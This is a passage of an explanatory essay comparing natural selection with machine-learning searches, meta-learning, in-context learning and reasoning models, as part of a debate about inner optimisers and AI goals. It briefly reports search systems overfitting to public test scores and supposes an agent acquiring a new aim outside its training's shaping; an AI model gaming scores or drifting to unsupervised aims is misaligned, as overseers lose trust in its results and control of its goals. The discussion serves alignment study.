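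There's a similar dispute about the fear of snakes. Shuvaev and colleagues list a monkey's fear of snakes among the abilities that appear soon after birth. A commenter on Turner's post says that more recent research points to a weaker bias, in which the visual system favors snake-like shapes and this makes it easier for the animal to learn to fear them. The genome would then need to specify much less, because selection would have supplied a bias in what the animal notices and the animal would learn the fear itself.

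Behaviour that appears at birth may have developed through earlier activity. In a 1950s debate over the pecking of newly hatched chicks, Daniel Lehrman cited research by Kuo that traced the pecking to movements the chick had made inside the egg. Lehrman thought that calling a behaviour innate stops people from asking how it develops. His point applies to both camps, since "innate" can mean that a gene wired a circuit, that activity before birth trained it, or only that nobody has yet found how the behaviour was learned.

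### Squeezing a trained network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues used artificial networks to test whether a small genome can encode a skill, which is partly a question about compression. For each task, they used a small network, the g-network (for genome), to generate the weights of a larger one, the p-network (for phenotype), which did the task.

To do this, they gave every neuron in the p-network a label of ones and zeros, a rough stand-in for the molecules on a real neuron's surface. The g-network took two neurons' labels as input and produced the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair gave all of the p-network's weights. Because the g-network had far fewer weights than the p-network, it could not store each connection separately and had to rely on patterns that many connections shared.

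They trained the pair in rounds:

1. Start the p-network with random weights and train it briefly on the task.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the p-network's new weights as closely as it can.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-network's approximation, and repeat.

They ran 500 rounds for handwritten digit recognition, then generated a fresh p-network from the g-network and tested it on new images before any further training. Guessing among the ten digits would be right 10 per cent of the time.

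| Task | Weights in the p-network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 set) | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

The most compressed version for digits stored its skill in 613 numbers. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, the score fell to chance, so the g-network had captured the arrangement of the connections and not just their typical strengths. In the video game BeamRider, performance also stayed close to the fully trained level at about 3,500-fold compression.

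The generated networks had a head start, but on the photographs they did not learn any faster. Once an ordinary network reached the score at which a generated network started, the two had matching learning curves. A network whose genome encoded digit recognition was slower than a random one to learn to recognise clothing, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Early layers trained on photographs respond to general features of images, and these did help with house numbers, but the last layers slowed learning.

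These experiments refute the inference that an animal with a small genome must be born knowing nothing. They don't show that evolution gave human brains skills in this way. Each genome encoded one task, and the compression was much weaker than the 16,000-fold or more that a human brain would need. The method also uses gradient descent in both loops, and each round writes learned weights back into the genome, which animals have no way to do. Shuvaev and colleagues call this feature biologically unrealistic, but argue that selection can produce a similar result by favouring animals that learn a useful behaviour quickly, until the behaviour needs little learning. The experiments demonstrate that compact genomes exist for some skills, but they don't establish whether random mutation and selection could find them.

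### Did evolution also set the starting weights?

In the earlier notation, w*(g, E) stood for what an animal with genome g has learned in environment E. Splitting the adult brain's connections into two parts makes room for innate wiring:

w*(g, E) = w₀(g) + Δ(g, E)

Here w₀ is the wiring before experience, and Δ is the change that experience makes. If evolution only searched over architectures and hyperparameters, w₀ would be random and everything useful would be in Δ. In a worm or a spider, most of the useful wiring is already in w₀. In humans, w₀ clearly includes the working circuits of the brainstem and hypothalamus, and probably some rough structure in the visual cortex. Nobody has shown that it includes abstract concepts, and the genome holds too little information to specify most of an adult's detailed knowledge.

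When selection changes w₀, it acts more like gradient descent than like tuning a learning rate, because the connections produce the favoured behaviour directly, without learning. But selection still works through a compressed code, so one mutation can alter a rule that affects millions of synapses, and it doesn't calculate a gradient. A closer match is transfer learning, in which engineers start a new network from weights that an earlier one learned. Some people therefore speak of "evolutionary pretraining", though Byrnes rejects that label for the cortex. Zador points out that engineers usually copy all or most of the weights, whereas the genome passes on only a small summary.

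Innate wiring also weakens Pope's inference from how little data people need. If part of the human advantage is in w₀, some of the data behind it came from the lives and deaths of ancestors, through selection over hundreds of millions of years. The photograph experiment shows how a head start can look like faster learning when we measure only how soon a learner reaches a given score.

Human motives come partly from the genome and partly from learning. Selection directly shaped the circuits that hunger depends on, so hunger isn't an accident of one person's upbringing. In Byrnes's account, those circuits also train the rest of the brain, which makes them more like a reward function that engineers write than like a goal that a network picks up in training. A taste for a particular dish, or a plan to open a restaurant, is learned and belongs to Δ. Anyone who argues from human motives to AI goals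 therefore has to specify whether they mean the drive or what people learned to want because of it.

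## How closely does natural selection resemble the searches that machine learning runs over architectures and learning rules?

In much of the human brain, selection seems to have worked by changing how the brain grows and learns. Some machine-learning programs search at the same level, over a learner's possible architectures and learning rules. How well these programs model evolution depends largely on how much of the learner they can change and how much their designers decided in advance.

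### One architecture search, step by step

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, automated the design of networks that label small colour photographs, using the same CIFAR-10 set as Shuvaev and colleagues. These networks slide small filters across a picture to pick out local patterns. Their designer must choose the size and number of filters in each layer, and which layers feed into which.

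A second network, the controller, made these choices. For each layer it picked a filter height and a filter width from a menu of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and a number of filters from a menu of 24, 36, 48 or 64. That gives only 64 combinations per layer, but about 10²⁷ designs for a network of 15 layers, even before counting the possible connections between layers. The search repeated these steps:

1. The controller output a design.
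2. The program built a new network to that design and trained it by gradient descent on 45,000 photographs, going through all of them 50 times.
3. The trained network labelled 5,000 other photographs. The program had held these out of training, so a network could not score well by memorising them.
4. The program cubed the network's accuracy to get a reward, and compared it with a running average of earlier rewards. A reward above the average made the controller more likely to repeat those choices, and a reward below it made the controller less likely to.
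5. The controller output another design, and training began again with a new network.

Cubing the accuracy widens the differences in reward between good designs. Improving accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent raises the reward from about 0.73 to 0.86.

The search tested 12,800 designs, training 800 networks at a time. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that it used 800 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, for two weeks. Zoph and Le then took the best design, adjusted its learning rate and a few other settings, and trained it fully. Their best network mislabelled 3.65 per cent of a separate set of test photographs, an error rate 0.09 percentage points lower than that of the previous best network of a similar kind.

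This procedure has the nested structure of the outer-loop comparison, but the controller doesn't work like natural selection. The controller is a network, and the updates in step 4 follow an estimated gradient of the expected reward. Other architecture searches use gradient descent more directly. DARTS, for example, turns the choice between designs into a set of continuous numbers and adjusts those. So comparing evolution with architecture search shows which level of a learning system evolution changed, but not how evolution searched.

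### Selection with and without inheritance

Some searches, called evolutionary searches, imitate natural selection. They keep a population of designs, copy the better ones with small random changes, train the copies, and drop some of the old designs. Real and colleagues ran a well-known search of this kind for image-recognition networks. Li and Talwalkar (2019) point out in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that researchers first have to define which mutations the program may make. The early searches trained every candidate in full, which took thousands of GPU-days.

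Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, is further from biology, despite its name. It trains many networks side by side. Every so often, the program replaces a poorly performing network's weights and hyperparameters with copies of a better one's, nudges the copied hyperparameters up or down, and continues training. Copying the weights is like giving a child its parent's memories at birth, and Pope's account of evolution depends on children not inheriting those memories.

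Li and Talwalkar tested how much these elaborate searches gain over chance. Their program drew designs at random from the same kind of menu and stopped training the unpromising ones early. They compared it with ENAS, then a leading architecture search:

| Task | Random search with early stopping | ENAS (published result) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs (error rate) | 2.85% | 2.89% |
| Predicting the next word (perplexity, where lower is better) | 56.4 | 56.3 |

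DARTS still did better than this version of random search, though by less than earlier comparisons had suggested. A second version of random search, in which all candidate designs shared one set of weights, reached the best result then known on the word-prediction task.

Random search keeps the best design it draws, but no design inherits anything from an earlier one. In nature, inheritance lets small improvements add up, and nobody would expect to get a working animal by drawing DNA letters at random. Random drawing does well only where the menu already contains many good designs. Engineers wrote these menus, usually for a small building block that the program repeated in a fixed layout. So on these two tasks, the people who wrote the menu deserve much of the credit for the final network.

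### Is the search the lead designer?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that the analogy requires the outer search to be the "lead designer", meaning that it determines what the inner algorithm is and how it works. Evolution designed the brain's algorithm from scratch, whereas an architecture search, in his words, only adjusts "a handful of legible adjustable parameters" in code that people wrote. If a search were the lead designer, the algorithm it produced might contain a reinforcement-learning system that the engineers had not written and might not notice.

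Zoph and Le's search fits his description. People chose to use filters, set gradient descent's learning rate to 0.1, and decided what would count as success. The controller picked numbers and connections. The paper notes that the controller could also choose the learning rate or other kinds of layer, but a person would have to add each of these to its options.

Byrnes aimed the objection at the standard comparison, but it also limits the outer-loop comparison. If evolution designed the whole learner, then an automated search that picks filter sizes corresponds to only a small part of what evolution did. The rest corresponds to the human work of inventing filters, gradient descent and the other parts of the learner. Byrnes's own version avoids this difficulty by comparing evolution to engineers, though engineers, unlike evolution, plan ahead.

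He also argues from the history of engineering. People who wanted to build a flapping aircraft studied birds and aerodynamics and tried things out, rather than breeding body plans over thousands of simulated generations. In 2021 he wrote that people had likewise invented every learning algorithm his readers would have heard of. His example was AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. People wrote the complicated combination of methods it uses to learn, except perhaps the values of some settings. He allowed that there might be exceptions, but thought it telling that none he knew of had produced state-of-the-art results.

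*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in 2020, describes a search for an entire update rule rather than a few settings. The search covers both what the learner should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. It was still unclear whether such a search could produce a rule that could compete with human designs.

### Do the results since 2025 weaken Byrnes's claim?

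*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper published in *Nature*, pursued the same idea on a larger scale. In ordinary reinforcement learning, researchers write equations that turn an agent's predictions and rewards into a loss. In this study, a neural network called the meta-network replaced those equations. Its initial weights were random, so it began as a random learning rule. The agents also made some predictions that researchers had given no meaning, so the search could find useful things to predict.

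A large population of agents learned by this rule, each in its own environment. The program used their performance to calculate a meta-gradient, the direction in which to change the meta-network so that agents using it would do better. The meta-gradient is the same kind of product as the earlier formula for a genome's effect on fitness through learning. Natural selection never calculates such a product, and acts on a change in the genome only when its carriers have more or fewer descendants.

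The researchers obtained one rule from 57 Atari games and used it to train agents on two other collections of games that the search had not used. They obtained a second rule from 103 environments and tested it on three other unfamiliar games, including NetHack. They report that the discovered rules beat or rivalled the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks, and that performance improved as they added environments and experience to the search.

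If these results hold up, Byrnes's claim that no automated search has produced a leading learning algorithm is no longer true. The results also weaken his argument that a search can't test many learning algorithms because each takes too much compute to run. Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rule worked for agents with far more weights and data than those in the search. Engineers can therefore search with small learners and use the result on large ones.

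But his description of evolution as the designer of the whole learner still has no counterpart in machine learning. The search produced only one component, the rule that defines the loss. People designed the framework around it and chose the environments, which supplied the rewards. Evolution also had to produce the drives that reward an animal, and the body and senses through which it learns.

The discovered rule is hard to read because it consists of a network's weights rather than an equation, although the researchers could tell that some of its predictions anticipated large rewards. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a different kind of search that produces readable code. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes. The system repeatedly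 gives some of the better-scoring programs to a large language model, which writes new variants, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). The evaluator runs each variant, and the good ones enter a database from which the system picks later parents.

Some of the resulting changes concern learning itself. Starting from a minimal skeleton, AlphaEvolve developed much of a gradient-based procedure for finding faster ways to multiply matrices. Over 15 mutations it changed the optimiser, starting weights, loss function and hyperparameters. It also found a way to run one heavily used operation in Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which reduced their training time by 1 per cent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers, the kind of network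 used in language models, while improving the model's quality.

The word "mutation" is a little misleading here, because AlphaEvolve works more like an engineer than like natural selection. Genetic mutations occur regardless of whether they would help the organism, whereas AlphaEvolve's language model has learned from a great deal of human code and writes changes that look promising. Byrnes contrasted human design, which people understand, with automated design, which puzzles them. AlphaEvolve fits neither category, because it is automated but people can understand what it produces.

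Several projects in 2026 automated more of the search's set-up. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs the starting architecture and the menu of alternatives, and a conventional search then explores them. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) uses neither a starting design nor a hand-written menu. *EvoX* (2026) adds another outer loop that evolves the search strategy itself, and reports better results than AlphaEvolve and similar systems on most of nearly 200 tasks. These systems do not need the human-written menu described in Byrnes's objection, but human designs still influence the search through the language model's training data.

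People may also have to edit what the search produces. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design learning algorithms for multiplayer games, and the resulting algorithms rivalled the best human designs across 18 games. However, the paper describes the search as most useful for proposing algorithms, with a researcher then deciding which components to keep or simplify. The reported algorithms came from a single run, so it's unclear how reliably another run would find equally good ones.

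Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that evolutionary coding systems still rely heavily on tuning. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, they recorded 121 runs of four such systems on mathematical and programming problems and used a language model to classify every edit, checking a sample against human judgements. Hyperparameter tuning was the most common kind of edit. Changes to a program's architecture were rarer but had about 1.55 times the odds of improving the score.

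They then took programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical problems and tuned only their numerical settings, allowing 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole run. Much of what the later rounds achieved could therefore have come from ordinary tuning. The final programs were also only a few steps removed from the starting program, with a median of six steps in mathematics and four in programming. Evolution built brains through a far longer series of inherited changes. These problems were not about designing learning algorithms, so the results can't settle Byrnes's claim, but they are a reason not to assume that a rising score means the search has invented something.

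Together, the newer results refute the strong version of his claim, that learning algorithms are a terrible fit for automated design. A weaker version still holds, that people, or language models that have learned from people, supply most of the learner's structure before any search begins.

### How much effort goes into each loop?

Pope thinks evolution differs from AI development mainly in how it divides optimisation between the outer loop (selection) and the inner loop (learning within a lifetime). If a human brain updates twice per second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes a single step. He argues that no sensible developer would give the inner loop a billion times more optimisation than the outer loop and then delete what the inner loop had learned.

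Architecture search can also involve many more inner steps than outer steps. Zoph and Le trained each candidate for 50 passes through 45,000 photographs, or 2.25 million photographs counting repeats, and each copy of the controller made an update after eight candidates. If a training step used 100 photographs, there were about 180,000 inner steps for each outer step. Pope's figure for evolution is several thousand times larger. In model-agnostic meta-learning, by contrast, the inner loop used only 10 to 40 times more compute than the outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop. Pope takes this as evidence that such uneven divisions are wasteful.

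Pope doubts that OpenAI spent as much compute in total on tuning GPT-4's architecture and training process as on its final training run. The number of inner steps per outer step doesn't measure this split between trying out set-ups and training the model to be released.

Tuning GPT-4 plausibly took less compute than its final training run. OpenAI reported predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. If all the tuning happened at that scale, it would have taken 1,000 to 10,000 trials to match the compute of the final run. But some trials may have been much larger, and OpenAI has not published a full account.

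Estimates for later years suggest the opposite. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. It combined press reports of the company's spending with its own estimates of the size of each released model's final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) made similar estimates for two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before listing on the stock exchange.

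| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final runs | Other spending per dollar spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $9.40 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $7.10 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $3.40 |

The other spending went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released, so only some of it was tuning. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer calculations. The figures for OpenAI can't show that Pope was wrong about GPT-4, because they are for 2024, well after the company trained that model, and rest partly on projections it showed to investors.

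His doubt is still a poor guide to AI development in general, because these three companies spent several times more on everything surrounding the final runs than on the runs themselves. The gap may have grown, since Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was due to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

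This makes AI development somewhat more like evolution than Pope allows. Companies train many models that they never release, and use the results to decide how to set up the next one. But a ratio of nine to one is far smaller than a billion to one. Developers also keep far more from a discarded model than evolution keeps from a dead animal, since they can save its weights, train another model on its outputs, or write down why it failed.

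### Likenesses and differences

The searches also differ from evolution in how they measure success. An architecture search trains a network and then tests it on held-out examples, whereas an animal learns, competes and reproduces in the same life, with no separate test. A search can also overfit to a fixed test. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from the programming contests on private test cases, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems they checked, meaning that gains on the public score did not carry over. Selection can likewise fit a species too closely to conditions that later change, but reproduction is not a proxy for some other result a designer wanted.

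| | Natural selection | Architecture search (Zoph and Le) | Search for a learning rule (Oh and colleagues) | Search over programs (AlphaEvolve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, which affect the body, innate wiring, drives and ways of learning | Filter sizes, numbers of filters and connections between layers | The weights of the meta-network that defines the loss | Code, beginning with a program that a person supplies |
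| What gets a score | Nothing explicitly; some genes leave more copies than others | Each trained network's accuracy on held-out photographs | The performance of agents that learn by the rule | Each program, on whatever the evaluator measures |
| What carries over between rounds | Genes and, in humans, some culture | The controller's weights, but not those of the trained networks | The improved meta-network | The better programs |
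| Who has foresight | Nobody | The engineers who write the menu and choose the test | The researchers who design the agents and choose the environments | The person who writes the evaluator and, to some extent, the language model that writes the variants |
| Main likeness to selection | – | New learners do not inherit what earlier ones learned | One inherited rule produces different learned behaviour in different environments | Better variants become the parents of later ones |

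## What if gradient descent itself produces a system that learns?

Zoph and Le wrote both loops of their program, but ordinary training may produce a second loop without anyone writing it. If gradient descent yields a network that keeps learning while its weights stay fixed, then gradient descent is the outer loop and the network's own learning is the inner one. The standard comparison between evolution and gradient descent would then regain much of its plausibility, because gradient descent, like natural selection, would have built a learner.

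### A learning algorithm inside fixed weights

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that had to choose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. After a few tries he gave them a new pair. The monkeys learned slowly at first, but after hundreds of pairs they usually needed only one try to learn which object to pick. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), the model in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) can explain this improvement, among other findings.

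The model is a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at each step and so can remember recent events without changing any weights. A game with two slot machines shows how such a network can come to learn. One machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the better machine differs from game to game. Training repeats these steps:

1. Start a new game, pick the better machine at random, and clear the network's activations.
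2. Let the network make 100 pulls, and feed back after each one which machine it pulled and whether it won.
3. Adjust the weights slightly so that high-scoring play becomes more likely.

A network that always pulls the left machine scores well in only half the games. To score well in nearly all of them, it has to try both machines, keep a record of the results in its activations, and settle on the better one. Once training has found weights that produce this behavior, they no longer need to change, because the network works out which machine is better in each new pair as it plays. Researchers call training that produces a learner meta-learning.

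Let w be the weights, T a particular game, and s*(w, T) what the activations come to hold after some play:

outer loop: choose w to maximise the score of s*(w, T) across many games

inner loop: reach s*(w, T) by playing T with the weights w

The weights are now where the genome was in the formula for evolution. Nobody wrote this network's rule for comparing slot machines, so Byrnes's objection in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that such searches only tune human designs doesn't fit it. But the rule covers only a narrow family of games, and the network can't use it to learn chess.

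In Wang and colleagues' account of the brain, however, the outer loop is learning within a lifetime, not evolution. Dopamine, a chemical that carries reward signals, drives slow changes in the synapses of the prefrontal cortex (the region behind the forehead). Those changes create a faster kind of learning that takes place entirely in the activity of the cells. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes the same two loops.

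In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023), Hattori and colleagues tested this idea in mice. The mice chose between options whose chances of reward switched from time to time, and over many sessions they got better at adjusting their choices from one trial to the next. This improvement depended on a particular form of synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Mice that were already experts could adjust within a session without that synaptic change. A newer study, *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, also found that long-term learning changes the neural activity behind moment-to-moment choices, although it did not examine synapses directly.

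Finding a learner inside a trained network would not show that gradient descent corresponds to evolution, because lifetime learning also produces a fast inner learner. The standard comparison would hold only if the network's inner learner did what lifetime learning does in people, which includes acquiring nearly everything they know.

### How a language model learns from its input

Language models improve at a task when their input contains examples of it, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model that sees five words of an invented code with their translations may translate a sixth correctly. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues claimed that transformers can learn in this way by carrying out gradient descent internally.

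To see how this is possible, suppose the input contains two examples, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and the task is to predict the output for 4. A program could fit y = wx to the examples by gradient descent. If it starts from w = 0 and measures the loss as half the sum of the squared errors, the slope of the loss is −(1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = −15. With a learning rate of 0.2, one step moves w to 3, and the predicted output for 4 is 12.

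A transformer can get the same answer without ever storing w. Its attention mechanism adds up information from earlier items in the input and counts each item according to how well it matches the current one. In a simplified form of attention, the match between two items is just the product of their inputs:

0.2 × (3 × 1 × 4 + 6 × 2 × 4) = 12

This is the gradient step in a different order. A second layer could carry out a second step, and so on up the network.

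Transformers can do this, but large language models may not. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* discounts a result of this kind because it involved a strange variant of gradient descent, in a simplified one-layer transformer, after training on very particular problems. The post also gives a reason to expect such algorithms to be rare. Genes build lasting structures, such as neurons, that act repeatedly, so a single mutation can set up a loop. A transformer uses each weight only once in a pass through the network, so every repetition of an inner loop needs its own weights in a later layer, and gradient descent would have to find all of them. This objection doesn't apply to recurrent networks, as the post acknowledges in a footnote.

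A commenter on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a later post by Byrnes, says that the number of gradient steps a transformer can imitate in one pass grows with its number of layers, not with the length of its input. A transformer with a hundred layers might imitate about a hundred steps, whereas training a network from scratch can take millions.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) give a more general account in *Learning without training*, which does not require the examples to come from a simple regression problem. In a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to a layer of ordinary weights. They show that adding context changes the second layer's output in the same way as changing its weights would. For example, suppose the weight is 2, and attention supplies 4 without the context and 6 with it. Adding the context raises the layer's output from 8 to 12, as would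 changing the weight to 3 and keeping the input at 4. The stored weight is still 2, and the equivalent change disappears when the context is removed.

This is why some people hesitate to call it learning. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, points out that a model can deduce an answer from examples without explicitly encoding what it has observed. The comparison with evolution depends much more on how far the inner learning can go than on which algorithm it uses. Natural selection built brains that learn by other means, and gradient descent could likewise build a network that learns by a quite different method. The limit on depth suggests that the inner learning can't go very far in a single pass.

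### Do long chains of thought meet Pope's conditions?

Reasoning models get around part of that limit by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token, or piece of text, they produce is added to the input, so the same weights run repeatedly and later steps can use the results of earlier ones. Developers train this with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding chains of thought that end in a correct answer. Gradient descent changes the weights between batches of chains, while within each chain the model tries ideas, detects mistakes and switches approach.

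In 2023 Pope listed three things that an AI developer would have to do to repeat what happened in human evolution:

1. Deliberately create an obvious inner optimiser whose loss function makes no mention of human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer optimiser.
3. Let it run freely, with no supervision or intervention from the outer optimiser.

He takes the inner loss in humans to be the brain's prediction errors together with its reward circuitry, neither of which includes genetic fitness. He advised anyone who suspected they had accidentally built such an optimiser to look for a part of the system that updates about a billion times more often than the explicit outer optimiser.

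After reasoning models appeared, one reader suggested that very long chains of thought on hard problems largely meet these conditions. Another replied that the cases differ in two ways. Training can act on the content of the reasoning, whereas evolution can't write an animal's observations into its offspring's genes. The model also doesn't start from scratch with each chain, because its weights still hold what it learned before, including a representation of human values.

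The second difference seems more important. An infant has to build its picture of the world during its lifetime, while a reasoning model begins every chain of thought with what it learned from an enormous amount of text. Pope's first condition fits badly for a related reason. A chain of thought has no reward circuitry to strengthen some thoughts and weaken others. When the model checks its work, it relies on standards already in its weights.

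His second condition is a matter of degree. If a chain runs to 100,000 tokens and we generously count each token as an inner step, the model takes 100,000 inner steps for each weight update. Pope's estimate for a human generation was 1.2 billion, or 12,000 times as many, though longer chains would narrow the gap.

The reply is right about supervision during training. Even if the reward depends only on the final answer, the update makes every step of a successful chain of reasoning more likely, so it shapes the reasoning directly, which selection based on the number of surviving offspring could not do. Developers could also grade the individual steps, though some people think that would be a bad idea for other reasons, and it would become harder if models stopped reasoning in human language. But the reply is much weaker after release, when an agent may work for days and no weight update follows.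 Any supervision then has to come from people or monitoring software.

### Can the system build new knowledge on its own?

Byrnes had already proposed a criterion, "Inner As AGI", for deciding which inner loops count. He argued in 2021 that the evolution analogy holds only if the inner algorithm is the AGI by itself, so that the outer algorithm doesn't need to run while the system works on a question. Humans meet this criterion when the outer algorithm is evolution, since they can understand a hard problem without waiting for their descendants to evolve, but not when it is synaptic change, because without that they would be like amnesiacs.

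Byrnes thought it unlikely that an AI could build an ever-growing body of knowledge without further weight updates, and he gave three reasons. But he called this claim the weakest link in that part of his argument, and conceded that if an AI did build knowledge this way, the evolution analogy would "plausibly be OK after all".

His first reason is that the more a model already knows, the less training rewards it for learning during a task. For example, a model can pass a quiz on a biology textbook by learning from the book during the task or by already knowing what is in it. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome was too small to store that much knowledge. His second reason is that developers would have to solve the core problem of AGI twice, once with a procedure that stores knowledge in weights and again with an unknown procedure that stores it in activations. Finally, he expected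 an inner learner found by search to run slowly. If it needed a memory, for instance, it might have to imitate one by multiplying matrices, even though the chip has real memory.

The first of these reasons looks weaker now than it did in 2021. A commenter on his later post observed that longer tasks in reinforcement learning put more pressure on a model to learn during the task. For example, an agent can't work out what is wrong with a particular piece of unfamiliar software from prior knowledge alone.

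In the later post and its discussion, Byrnes proposed a more concrete test. A language model would be trained on text with all linear algebra removed, along with everything that depends on it, and then given several linear algebra textbooks in its input. He strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further. The concepts of linear algebra are explained in terms of one another, so someone who doesn't know what a matrix is can't follow a sentence about eigenvectors. A student overcomes this over weeks because her brain changes as she reads, whereas the model's weights stay the same on every pass, and it has a fixed number of layers in which to work up from matrices to eigenvectors.

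The main reply was that the model can write notes. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can add an explanation in its own words to the context, where its early layers can pick it up quickly on later passes. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook material, and that no textbook could teach the subject in a single pass. His opponent thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers and to notice when an explanation had failed. The opponent also doubted that automating AI research would require concepts as new as those of linear algebra.

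According to Byrnes, nobody had run the experiment, so the disagreement is about how much understanding written text can convey, and also partly about transformers. Byrnes grants that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its memory could in principle imitate another algorithm changing a billion weights, but he doubts that training would ever find such a network or that it would run on a reasonable amount of compute.

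Existing demonstrations of in-context reinforcement learning don't settle how much a system produced by gradient descent can learn on its own. One commenter cited agents that had learned by imitating the records of other agents' training, and claimed that they improved on their teachers. Byrnes replied that the published graph showed only faster progress. Someone who has watched a friend work out how to beat an opponent in a video game will win sooner than the friend did because they have learned about that opponent, without having learned how to learn. The commenter conceded the point for that graph. Another commenter reported training a small recurrent network to imitate a learning rule for slot machines over 50 steps, and said it kept learning successfully through step 100. The network did learn beyond its training horizon, but on a task much simpler than inventing a field of mathematics.

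The test may also be too strict. Most people couldn't reinvent much of linear algebra alone and without paper, but we still call them generally intelligent. A model could fail Byrnes's test and still learn a good deal with its weights fixed, so it makes more sense to ask how much of a system's competence comes from each loop than whether it passes.

### Long contexts, written memory and continued training

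An agent with a long context can read a whole codebase and work in it competently for hours. But as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* observes, a model loses everything it learned in context when the conversation ends, because nothing carries it into the weights, and even a very long context only delays this.

Written memory removes that particular problem. An agent can save notes to a file and read them the next day. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that newer models use such notes more successfully, although Kimi K2.5 tended to treat any note at the start of its context as important and kept bringing up an irrelevant one that Claude ignored. The post expects notes and long contexts to become quite useful as a form of continual learning during 2026 and 2027. Byrnes would not count them as continual learning. He compares the agent to a man from 30,000 BC with a database of modern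 textbooks, who could look up the safety limits for pulsed lasers but would need years of study to understand them. The comparison is fair for wholly new fields, but most of what an agent needs to write down at work, such as a client's preferences or the cause of last week's bug, involves concepts it already has.

Developers can also keep training the weights. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, 2026) presents self-distillation as a practical way for a model to keep learning from demonstrations. In distillation, a model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, and in self-distillation the model is its own teacher. If this works over long periods, the system can build lasting knowledge, but only while the outer algorithm is running, as synaptic change is in a person. Such a system therefore supports the outer-loop comparison.

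Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, from February 2026, is harder to classify. Gradient descent trains one network to produce small sets of extra weights for another. The first network can then turn a document into new weights immediately, without further gradient descent. Byrnes doesn't regard this as real continual learning. But it is structurally closer to evolution than in-context learning is, because gradient descent has built a learner that stores what it learns in weights.

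| System | What changes as it works | What lasts | Which comparison fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model answering from what it already knows | Activations | Nothing | Outer-loop comparison |
| Agent with a long context | Activations and text | Nothing after the task | Outer-loop for most of its knowledge, standard for what it picks up during the task |
| Agent with written memory | Activations and text | Its notes | The same, with the standard comparison gaining as more of its competence comes from notes |
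| Model that continues to train | Weights | New weights | Outer-loop comparison |
| Model that founds a new field on fixed weights (hypothetical) | Activations and text | Its notes | Standard comparison |

A single system can fit both comparisons. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 conference paper, treats a language model's parameters as slow weights and its context as fast weights, and improves both. The context absorbs what is specific to a task, so the parameters stay closer to those of the original model. This combination needed as little as a third of the data that reinforcement learning on the parameters alone required, and the model forgot less of what it could already do. Gradient descent is the inner loop relative to the engineers' choice of set-up, and the outer loop relative to learning in the context. Synaptic change in Hattori's mice is likewise an inner loop relative to evolution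 and an outer loop relative to the trial-by-trial learning of an expert mouse.

The right comparison for a trait of an AI system depends on which loop produced the trait. A model learns English through gradient descent, and a person learns it during their lifetime, so for that trait gradient descent is comparable to lifetime learning. But if an agent with fixed weights acquired a new aim from its own notes during a month of work, gradient descent would have shaped the agent's ability to learn but not the aim itself. Its role would then be much closer to the one evolution played for us.

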